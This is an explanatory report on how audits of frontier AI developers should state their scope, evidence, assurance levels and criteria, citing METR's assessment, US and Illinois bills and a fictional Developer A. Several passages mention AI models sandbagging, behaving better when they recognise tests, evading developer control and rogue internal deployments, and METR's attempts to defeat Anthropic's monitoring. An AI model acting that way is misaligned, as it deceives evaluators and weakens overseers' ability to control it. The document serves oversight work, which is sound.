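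Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. The evidence came from several kinds of source:

| How METR got the evidence | Examples |
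|---|---|
| Its own tests | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own; eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure |
| Information from the companies | Internal use of AI agents; monitoring systems; incidents reported privately |
| Assurances from the companies | That they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible |
| Work inside a company | A METR researcher's attempts to defeat Anthropic's monitoring software |
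| Public sources | System cards; reports of how AI performs in real work |

A good list of materials separates these sources, because they deserve different amounts of trust. METR could check its own test results, but the assurance about training may have been much harder to check. That assurance also contributed to the important finding that companies could probably catch misbehaviour by monitoring the models' reasoning, so the finding would be weaker for any company that was wrong about its own training.

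The list should also show which company each piece of evidence came from. METR tried to defeat monitoring software only at Anthropic, where a staff member had started that work separately from the wider project. A reader who saw "tested monitoring systems from the inside" in a list covering four companies might assume METR had done this at all of them.

The assessment's conclusion about rogue agents inside a company doesn't show, for example, whether an outsider could get help with a pathogen from a public model. The public report also isn't meant to rank the four companies. METR wrote a private report for each one and tried not to invite salient comparisons between them in the public version. A statutory auditor couldn't do the same, because the law requires a conclusion about a particular developer.

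Some omissions are harder to see because participants could leave silently at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information. SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House accord alongside these four companies but are not in the report. A reader can't tell whether METR never approached them, they declined or they dropped out.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. The report states that, except where noted, the redactions did not affect its conclusions. METR acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement and that the removed material included interesting details that supported its main claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, but an audit report under a statute would need firmer rules, because if clients can quietly withdraw, the auditor is likely to publish mainly on companies that expect to do well.

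The list of materials should also identify the version of each document the auditor read, because developers revise their documents. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it identified the version of 11 February and committed to publishing an updated review if later public changes materially affected its opinions. The report should also explain what any large numbers cover. Anthropic's search for incidents covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and the Members of Congress asked which period, models and types of evaluation these came from. Without that information, no one outside the company can tell whether the search covered nearly all of its evaluation runs or a small fraction.

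### When a conclusion expires

METR's report came out about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months, and it tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Anthropic's August report became outdated even faster in one respect, because the company had a new "most capable" model 18 days after publishing it.

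A report can limit its conclusion to models up to a certain level of ability. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns an argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its conclusion does not extend to the much stronger Mythos Preview. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its assessment of two Claude models would also apply to future models within a specified range. This could save a lot of repeated work, but someone has to judge correctly whether each new model falls within the range.

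The U.S. House of Representatives bill instead relies on rules about change. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a catastrophic risk assessment, such as releasing the weights, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model. The definition is somewhat circular, because the developer must already know that a change calls for an assessment to recognise it as substantial. It may also miss internal models, since the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set more detailed criteria.

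An IVO's duty to update its findings doesn't depend on this definition. New information, an unexpected ability or a material change to a model could each be enough. The IVO would have to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days of determining that any of the following was true:

- Its earlier finding that the developer was achieving acceptable risk mitigation is no longer valid.
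- The corrective actions it recommended would no longer be adequate.
- Something the developer told the Under Secretary after the last assessment is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading.

The supplemental report must explain what prompted it, assess whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe, and list any further corrective actions. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. If everyone took the maximum time, the Under Secretary would receive the developer's response and the IVO's opinion four weeks after the IVO first recognised the problem. If the IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

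The seven days start when the IVO reaches its determination, not when the model changes. Section 5 of the bill gives the IVO access to information on request but doesn't require the developer to tell the IVO about changes, so an IVO that didn't ask might learn of a change months later. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident, and this would help if the change had already caused a problem.

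The duty to publish applies to the IVO's regular reports but not to its supplemental ones, so the public might not hear about an update and could go on relying on a conclusion that the IVO had abandoned. The bill would not require compliance auditors to update their reports between annual audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when their assumptions stop being true. Each certificate would specify the model version, safeguards and means of access it depends on, and the changes that would require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would be open to question or downgraded until someone reviewed it. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year and do extra reviews after releases or incidents, while software would continuously monitor for changes in settings.

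There are precedents in other fields. Organisations with information-security certificates must maintain their controls continuously, and aviation companies must seek an amendment to their approval if a change means they no longer meet its requirements. But AI systems may change far more often than products in other regulated industries, and there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count. If a certificate lapsed every time an engineer adjusted a filter, it would rarely be valid and readers would learn to ignore its status. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that audits with automatic downgrading might be feasible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Until such audits exist, an auditor can at least write the conditions into the report for readers to check.

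### An example: Developer A

Developer A is a fictional frontier developer with two models. The public can use Model P through an app or a programming interface. Model R is more capable, and only employees can use it, mainly to write and run code on the company's own systems. The audit period is 1 January to 30 June 2028. A vague scope paragraph might read:

> The auditor assessed Developer A's frontier AI systems and safety practices during the first half of 2028. The work included reviewing relevant documents, interviewing key staff and technical testing. It did not cover certain matters.

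All of this could be true, but it would be equally true of almost any other audit. A precise version is longer:

> The auditor examined Developer A, Inc. and its subsidiary A Compute, LLC, which stores the model weights, for the period 1 January to 30 June 2028. It considered new information about that period until 28 July. The audit covered Model P, versions 2.0 and 2.1, with the safeguards in the public app and programming interface, and Model R from its first internal use on 9 February. It excluded versions of Model P adapted for eleven business customers, because time ran out. It covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the team had no specialists in them. The criteria were version 4 of the safety framework until 14 April and version 5 afterwards. The auditor tested every part except the one on staff training,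 which it only read. It read the records of all six decisions to release a model or put one into internal use, checked a random 60 of 1,900 monitoring alerts, interviewed 22 employees and inspected the logs of access to model weights, which were missing for 3 to 19 March. Developer A stated that it had no other frontier models, and the auditor did not verify this. The conclusions about either model lapse if Developer A replaces it with a new version, weakens its safeguards or gives it new tools.

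Only the precise version lets a reader answer questions like these:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the auditor examine the company's most capable known model? | Yes, Model R, from the first day of internal use |
| Do the findings apply to a bank's adapted version of Model P? | No, the auditor didn't examine it |
| Did the auditor find the risk of nuclear misuse to be low? | No, the audit didn't cover it |
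| Which promises applied to a release on 2 April? | Those in version 4 of the framework |
| Should the report mention a May incident that came to light on 10 August? | No, the auditor had stopped considering new information |
| Does the audit rule out a third frontier model? | No, it relies on the company's word |
| Do the findings still hold if Model P gains a payment tool in September? | No, a new tool ends the conclusions about that model |

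The precise paragraphs make both parties look worse, because the auditor admits that it ran out of time and lacked specialists, and the company has to explain why its logs are missing. An auditor hoping for a contract next year may well prefer the vague version, which is a good reason for a law or professional standard to require these details. The missing logs would matter most to a reader worried about theft, because someone could have copied the weights on any of those 17 days.

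## How should the report describe its methods, limits and level of assurance?

Developer A's missing logs would worry a reader less if the auditor had other evidence of who opened the model weights during those 17 days. The company's engineers might swear that nobody did, or the storage system might have automatically recorded large transfers. The transfer record would be stronger evidence, because the engineers could be mistaken or covering for a colleague, and they would find the record much harder to change. The reader therefore needs to know which evidence the auditor had.

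Accountants can leave some of this unsaid because their readers know roughly what a financial audit involves, but AI auditing has no such common practice. *Independent Evaluations*, by NTIA, a US government agency that studied AI accountability, says that disclosing scope and methodology is critical where there are no consensus standards, because readers otherwise can't understand an audit or compare it with another.

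### How far the evidence depends on the developer's word

If a company promises in its framework to test for biological-weapons risks before every release, an auditor could look into whether it does so in at least five ways. The table lists them from most to least dependent on the company's word.

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Asks the release manager what happened | The manager may misremember, or describe the policy instead of the practice |
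| Observation | Watches staff take one release through the approval process | Staff know that someone is watching, and other releases may have gone differently |
| Inspection of records | Compares the year's release dates with the dates on the test reports | The company wrote the records and chose which ones to hand over |
| Repeating a procedure | Reruns the company's test and compares the scores | The test may be a poor one, and the company supplied the model and the instructions |
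| The auditor's own model tests | Gives the model a different test, which the company has never seen | The testers may fail to bring out what the model can do |

The order is only rough. An automatic log that staff can't edit is much better evidence than a spreadsheet someone filled in the week before the auditor arrived, though both are records. The order also doesn't measure usefulness. The auditor's own test shows what the model can do, but only the records can show whether the company waited for its own results before the release. To find out whether the head of safety would dare to delay a launch, the auditor has to talk to people.

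Interviews are weak evidence on their own. Under US financial auditing standards, an auditor can't conclude that a control works just because staff said so. A signed statement from the company is no stronger, although lying in one may have legal consequences.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that safety documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, not how it works in practice. It also says that outsiders who rerun a developer's tests can find mistakes in the original set-up, biased scoring, and results that change with small differences in wording. Someone who only read the test design would probably miss most of this. But an exact repeat requires a near-identical model and full documentation, including the prompts and scoring rules, and frontier models give varying answers even under the same conditions. The auditor should therefore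 state in advance how closely its score must match the developer's.

The report should also make clear who ran the model in each test, because even a test the auditor wrote may be less independent than it sounds. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 international exercise for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform, and the records don't show Kenya running any model itself. If a developer likewise ran an auditor's test on its own platform and sent back the scores, the auditor would again be taking the company's word for the results.

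### Reasonable and limited assurance

Established auditing has two standard levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the company complied in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does much less work, often relying mainly on interviews and on checking whether figures look plausible, and states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company did not comply."

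A reader who doesn't know the convention could easily miss the difference between these two sentences. An auditor who has barely looked can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention. In finance, the audit of a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, while a review of its quarterly figures usually gives only limited assurance. Neither term corresponds to a percentage, and even reasonable assurance leaves some risk that the auditor is wrong.

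*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, argues that auditors can already use ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. The standard distinguishes five roles, including the party responsible for the subject of the audit and the party that commissions the work. In Illinois, the developer will fill both roles. ISAE 3000 supplies the structure of an audit and the two levels of assurance, but as BABL AI concedes in the paper's title, someone still has to supply the content, such as what counts as an adequate test for biological risk.

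SB 315 does not explicitly require either level of assurance, but its reference to generally accepted auditing standards may lead auditors to choose one and state which.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The costs below are their rough estimates.

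| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a small amount of internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
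| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the insides of key systems; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
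| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams with full access; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is the evidence the auditor relies on. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can report finding no obvious problems. One sample conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases the conclusions mainly on direct evidence, such as by reproducing some of the company's tests and confirming that staff followed the release procedure.

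At both of these levels, the auditor assumes that the company isn't trying to deceive. Audits at either level can catch carelessness, and an AAL-2 audit can also catch a company that reports only its favourable test results, but neither gives much assurance against an elaborate fraud. At AAL-3, the conclusion should be highly likely to be true. AAL-4 is for conclusions that must hold up even if a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat. The proposal borrows from arms control for this level because governments might one day need to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

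Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year, given some investment, and considered AAL-4 not yet feasible. Access has improved since. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter, describes a pilot that demonstrated one way to give auditors secure access to confidential information. Neither amounts to an AAL-3 audit, which also requires years of monitoring and the authority to investigate anything.

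AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", a name accountants also use for a category of engagement, but Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions wouldn't count such an engagement as an audit. An auditor who uses the phrase should say which meaning they intend.

Each level also combines requirements for access, time, methods and independence, so a real audit may not match any one level. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* looked at whole companies and used the models' raw reasoning, which goes beyond AAL-1 in some respects, but the assessment lasted only four weeks. AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, so an Illinois auditor paid by the developer couldn't reach that level however much access it had. An AAL-2 audit might cost about as much as the maximum Illinois penalty for a first failure to have any audit, so a developer that cares only about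 money has little reason to buy more than the law requires.

The report would be more informative if it gave a level of assurance for each main conclusion instead of one for the whole report. Developer A's auditor read the records of all six decisions to release a model or put one into internal use, so its conclusion about those decisions is fairly strong. But it has only the company's word that there were no other frontier models. A single level would overstate the assurance for the second conclusion or understate it for the first.

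### What to disclose about model tests

As with red-team attacks, failure in a model test is weaker evidence than success. A model that fails to build a cyberattack might have managed it with better instructions, better tools or more attempts. Readers can't interpret a reassuring result without knowing how much work the testers put into drawing out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation.

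Suppose the auditor gives Model R 100 hacking tasks, and Developer A's framework sets the danger threshold at 50. After two days the model completes 31. The testers improve its tools and instructions, and after three more weeks it completes 48 before the money runs out. Reporting that "Model R scored 48, below the threshold" would be accurate but badly misleading, because the score was still rising when the testers stopped, and someone with another month might well get it past 50. The auditor should report the time spent, the tools and number of attempts allowed, and whether the last round of effort still produced gains.

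The score also depends on chance. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the kind of hacking the company worries about, a score of 48 is compatible with a true success rate of about 38 to 58 percent, so the auditor cannot tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

No auditor can test every ability to its limit. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a meeting of evaluators at which it was still unclear how to prioritise elicitation and how flexible a report template should be when evaluations vary so much. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes elicitation experiments in its guidance on automated tests. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. An auditor could follow such guidance and note any departures, so that readers wouldn't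 have to judge every detail themselves.

The report also has to show that the auditor tested the right system. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends a test environment that reflects real production conditions, where evaluators access the system the same way its users do. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, asks for versions as close as possible to what the developer will release, including the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. Tests of the release version show what a customer could get from the model today, while tests of the unprotected versions show what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights. If an auditor reported only one "biological risk score", readers could not tell which of these it described.

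Even then, the company might later release a slightly different model from the one it gave the testers. At AAL-2, auditors would check for this by developing a statistical signature of the audited model and comparing it with the model that customers use. If nobody did this, the report should state that the only evidence of a match is the developer's assurance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers misrepresent AI capabilities, offers a checklist called VERSIO-AI, which auditors could also use to report the details that readers need to reconstruct a tested model's configuration.

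Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. They may also perform below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Test recognition mainly undermines results about conduct, such as whether a model obeys its instructions when nobody appears to be watching, while sandbagging undermines results about ability. Either problem makes reassuring results doubtful, though worrying results are still informative.

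The auditor should therefore report whether the testers looked for signs of either problem, what access they had to do so, how often they found such signs and whether the results differed when the signs appeared. Finding no signs is weak evidence if the testers saw only the model's final answers. Brundage and colleagues place the investigation of sandbagging at AAL-2, where auditors have some access to a model's internals, and count sandbagging among the behaviours that are difficult to detect. An auditor without that access should present a low score as the least the model can do.

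Scores can also be too high, because a model trained on the questions may reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly compares the model's performance on these with the rest. A report that gives both scores lets readers see any gap between them.

Publishing a detailed biological test could help someone build a weapon, and a published test soon becomes useless. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends withholding details that could enable misuse or undermine the evaluation, while still reporting the method, configuration, uncertainty and limitations. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations developed in consultation with 23 experts, aims partly to help outsiders judge whether a developer's model report has enough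 detail.

### Noting a limitation, qualifying a conclusion and declining to give one

A long list of an audit's limits at the back of the report doesn't tell the reader which ones matter. Financial auditors decide what to write by asking whether the missing evidence could change the conclusion and, if so, how much of it.

Suppose Developer A made the auditor read the six release and internal-use decisions on its premises and wouldn't allow copies. This slowed the work, but the auditor saw every page and had time to check the dates. The auditor notes the restriction under methods and doesn't change the conclusion.

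The missing logs are more serious. The auditor can't tell whether staff followed the rules on access to model weights from 3 to 19 March, and a breach in those days could have been material. But the problem affects one control for 17 of the 182 days in the audit period. The auditor qualifies the conclusion:

> Except for the possible effects of the missing access logs for 3 to 19 March, Developer A substantially complied with its safety framework.

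A reader can still rely on the rest.

Now suppose that Developer A had refused to let the auditor examine Model R or see any records of its use. Model R is the company's most capable known model, and much of the framework applies to it, so no "except for" could contain the gap. The auditor declines to give a conclusion, which accountants call a disclaimer of opinion:

> Developer A did not provide access to Model R or to records of its use. The auditor could not obtain enough evidence to conclude whether Developer A substantially complied with its safety framework, and expresses no conclusion.

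The auditor may still describe what it found out about Model P, but readers shouldn't treat that as a partial pass.

A disclaimer means that the auditor lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion, not that the company failed. If the March logs had been complete and had shown an engineer copying the weights without approval, the auditor would have reported a finding instead of a limitation. If the auditor had found such breaches throughout the safety system, the right conclusion would have been that the company did not comply.

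The company and auditor could easily avoid an embarrassing disclaimer by agreeing at the start that Model R is out of scope, so that the report can give a clean conclusion about everything else. In a statutory audit the auditor should refuse, because the law requires the audit to cover the developer's compliance as a whole, not only the parts that are convenient to examine. A reader of a voluntary audit has to check the scope paragraph for exclusions like this.

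Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite the international and US accounting standards on modified opinions, ISA 705 and AS 3105, but those standards direct the auditor only to qualify or withhold the opinion, not to assume that the hidden material is bad. An adverse inference would give companies a stronger reason to cooperate, but it could be unfair to one that was protecting, for example, classified information. The proposal includes arbitration for such disputes.

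The Illinois list of contents doesn't provide for a disclaimer, and it is unclear from the statute whether a report without a conclusion would satisfy the developer's duty to have an audit. If it would, a company with something to hide might prefer a disclaimer to an honest finding.

### What evaluation reports used to leave out

The best available baseline comes from April 2025. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 earlier papers and drew up a checklist of the context that a reader needs. It asks for justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout, and for six kinds of information:

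- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the findings will become obsolete
- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and funding they had
- how they were chosen and paid, which the checklist calls "integrity"
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

They then scored 20 published reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if it was absent, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for comprehensive reporting. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and worst on integrity (0.15) and access (0.35). No report scored 2 for access, and 13 scored 0. Twelve reports gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described the evaluators' background.

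Most of the 20 reports were developers' own papers and system cards. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute averaged just under 1.0, compared with about 0.8 for the developers' reports. But all seven scored zero on integrity, while three of the developers' reports scored 1. Being independent does not seem to have prompted the outside organisations to explain who had chosen and paid them.

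The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that admitted having no review process, and justified this, would have earned a 2 for it. The researchers assigned the scores by hand, and another team might have distinguished "minimal" from "comprehensive" differently. Reporting also varied within a single company: the average scores of Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

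No one appears to have repeated the exercise on the reports of 2026, so it isn't clear how much has changed. The nearest later evidence comes from Adan and colleagues, who compared African evaluation projects with the AEF-1 standard in November 2026. They found that both projects involving Kenya's institute lacked independent access, and judged two university or non-governmental projects, in South Africa and Uganda, to be closest to the standard. But they examined the evaluators' working conditions rather than how complete their reports were, and they note that the standard fits several cases imperfectly.

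### Disclosing access and publication limits under AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025, and it addresses the two items on which reports had scored worst. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems and that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. According to Adan and colleagues, the standard says an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access to the model and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power for exploratory tests, and the freedom to decide on the scope, methods and presentation of results.

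SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it meets the standard. Its public reports disclose:

- which model configurations it could use, and for how long
- whether this access was insufficient and, if so, how that probably affected its judgement of the risk
- whether it received funding, and any other relevant conflicts of interest
- whether redactions materially affect the conclusions

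Developers see these reports before publication and may identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable.

An auditor could adopt all of this with little change. The rule on insufficient access is especially useful because the auditor must state both what access they had and how its limits affect the findings, so readers don't have to work out the consequences themselves. For example, an auditor might write, "We had API access for three weeks, which was too short to test attacks with several stages, so the risk may be higher than our results suggest."

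Access promised in September 2026 has made such disclosures more important. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can ensure that the results are useful. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators inside the companies to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the evaluation. The terms can matter as much as the access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights beforehand, so that a developer can't narrow them after an evaluator finds something worrying. It also warns that too much developer control over the evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's credibility.

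Bak-Coleman (2026) points out a weakness in disclosure rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The hope of future access can sway an evaluator just as next year's fee can, and AEF-1 can't prevent that. He also argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. His example is invented, but the incentive is real whether or not any evaluator has given in to it. Adan and colleagues treat the problem as a question of who controls the access and whether they can withdraw it. An auditor could at least state in the report when its access ends, who decides whether to renew it and whether the developer may cancel it early.

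## How does an auditor judge whether a safety framework is adequate?

Even with complete access to a company, an auditor needs a standard outside the company's safety framework to judge whether the framework is adequate. The company writes the framework, so it can write a weak one that is easy to follow. Suppose Developer A promised to test every new model for biological-weapons risks and to "consider appropriate safeguards" if the results were worrying. Its managers could read an alarming result, briefly consider safeguards, decide against them and release the model without breaking the promise. An auditor assessing adequacy would have to explain what was wrong with the promise itself.

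### Possible criteria

| Criterion | Question for the assessor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The statute's list of topics | Does the framework cover every topic? | A vague paragraph may count as covering one |
| The developer's own risk thresholds | Would the framework keep risk below the level the developer calls unacceptable? | The developer chooses the level |
| An outside norm, such as the EU Code of Practice | Does the framework meet the norm? | The norm may also leave the level to the developer |
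| The FRONTIER Act's test | Do a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk? | Nobody can estimate either side precisely |

The list of topics is the easiest to apply, but a company can write about a topic without dealing with the risk. The list in the U.S. House of Representatives bill has nine items, including risk thresholds, model-weight security and the response to safety incidents. Two items refer to "such mitigation", but none requires the developer to set out which safeguards it will apply once a model crosses a threshold. The Under Secretary could add this to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

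An assessor who used the developer's own thresholds would start from the harm that the company says it wants to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The assessor could judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would plausibly prevent harm on that scale, but not whether they make it unlikely enough, because OpenAI doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. OpenAI's threshold is also far higher than the one in Illinois law, so an incident that killed 500 people could be a catastrophe under that law without counting as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

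The EU Code of Practice is stricter about how a company sets its thresholds. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks. Companies that sign must describe and justify their criteria for accepting a risk, and outline the safeguards they would need at each tier of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and the company must define at least one that its model has not yet reached, according to the extract in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). This prevents a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

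Under the Code, a company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company must also assess the framework itself. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it must do this at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is concern about the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Any update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. These requirements give an outside assessor much more to check than a list of topics does, but the company still carries out the assessment and decides how much risk is acceptable.

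### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The FRONTIER Act would set a legal test for that last decision instead of leaving it to the company's framework. The IVO's standard would be "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

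Taken literally, the test compares two sums. For one, the assessor multiplies the value of each possible benefit by its probability and adds up the results. For the other, the assessor does the same with the possible catastrophes, using the probabilities that remain once the safeguards are in place. Suppose two IVOs do this for Developer A's public model, Model P, and agree on everything except one number:

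| Estimate for one year | First IVO | Second IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance that Model P enables a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Deaths in such a pandemic | 1 million | 1 million |
| Loss, at $10 million per life | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Verdict | Adequate | Inadequate |

The break-even point is a chance of 1 in 500, and the two estimates fall on either side of it. Both IVOs may have been careful. They have no record of AI-enabled pandemics from which to calculate a rate, so each has to estimate how many people want to start one, what share of them would use Model P, how often they would get past its safeguards, and how likely its help would be to make them succeed. If the IVOs differ by a factor of less than three on each of these four estimates, all in the same direction, their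 final figures can differ by a factor of 50.

They could disagree about the benefits too, because the bill doesn't define them. One IVO might count the full value of a drug that Model P helped discover. Another might count almost nothing, because a rival's model would have found the same drug a month later. The same question arises for risk if a terrorist could get equally good help elsewhere. The blogger thezvi approves of Anthropic's August risk report for covering both the absolute risk and the risk that Anthropic adds to what other companies already create. An IVO could also do both, but it should use the same baseline for benefits and risks, because a developer that counted all of the benefits and only the added risk could justify almost any release.

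Even with perfect estimates, the test has odd results. It would permit higher risks as models became more useful. If Model P's expected benefits were $2 trillion a year, for example, it would pass with a 1 in 6 chance of killing a million people. The test also wouldn't require cheap precautions. Suppose the first IVO is right and a $10 million filter would halve the risk. The filter would prevent $500 million in expected losses, but Model P already passes without it.

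IVOs would propose their own methods when they applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes this arrangement because it sets one public standard without fixing a single testing method in law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also praises the bill's flexibility.

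The drawback is that the developer picks the IVO, so an IVO known for low estimates might attract more business. The threat of losing its licence may not deter such an IVO much. If the true chance of a pandemic is 1 in 200 a year, there is a 95 percent chance that ten years will pass without one, and during that time the IVO's low estimate will seem right.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill lets companies make the initial decision to release a dangerous model when they have a strong incentive to release it. The group credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment. But an IVO might report only every six months, so a model could be in use for months before the next report.

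An IVO could make its judgement easier to challenge by reporting the break-even point as well as the verdict. It might write that Model P's benefits outweigh its risk if the yearly chance of a pandemic is below 1 in 500, and that its own estimate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000. A reader who thought the chance was 1 in 200 would then know that they disagreed with the verdict because of this estimate.

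### Working through a framework

Because the calculations are so uncertain, an auditor will probably spend most of their time examining the developer's reasoning, from the threats it considers to its decisions about releasing models.

A company is unlikely to manage a threat that its framework omits. METR's comparison of 12 published frameworks in December 2025 found large differences in coverage. Google DeepMind's covered five areas, including manipulation and misalignment, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The American definitions of catastrophic risk include a model that evades its developer's control, so an assessor applying them would have asked Meta why its framework omitted this risk. A company may have a good reason for an omission, and if it states the reason, the assessor can judge whether it still holds. Cohere, for example, explained that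 it left out autonomy risks because the research on them was methodologically immature.

The thresholds also need to be clear enough that two people would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Microsoft rated a model "high" if it gave an expert "meaningful uplift" in developing a new chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. An assessor couldn't tell whether an increase in experts' success rate from 30 to 45 percent was meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement was more precise. AI would have to produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. An assessor could measure that, but the company might not know it had crossed the threshold until after months of very fast progress.

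A framework's adequacy also depends on the baseline it uses to measure added risk. OpenAI compared the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from tools in 2021. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival already offered an equally dangerous model, Meta's might not cross the threshold, whereas under OpenAI's baseline both models could. A fixed baseline also stops each company's increasingly dangerous models from raising the level of risk that other companies can accept.

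To judge evidence that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, the assessor has to consider how well the tests represent the threat, how hard the testers tried and how old the results are. A company may give a model better tools in May and still rely on a test from February. Some frameworks have rules to prevent this. Naver's required a new evaluation every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, whichever came first. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had not committed to a regular testing schedule.

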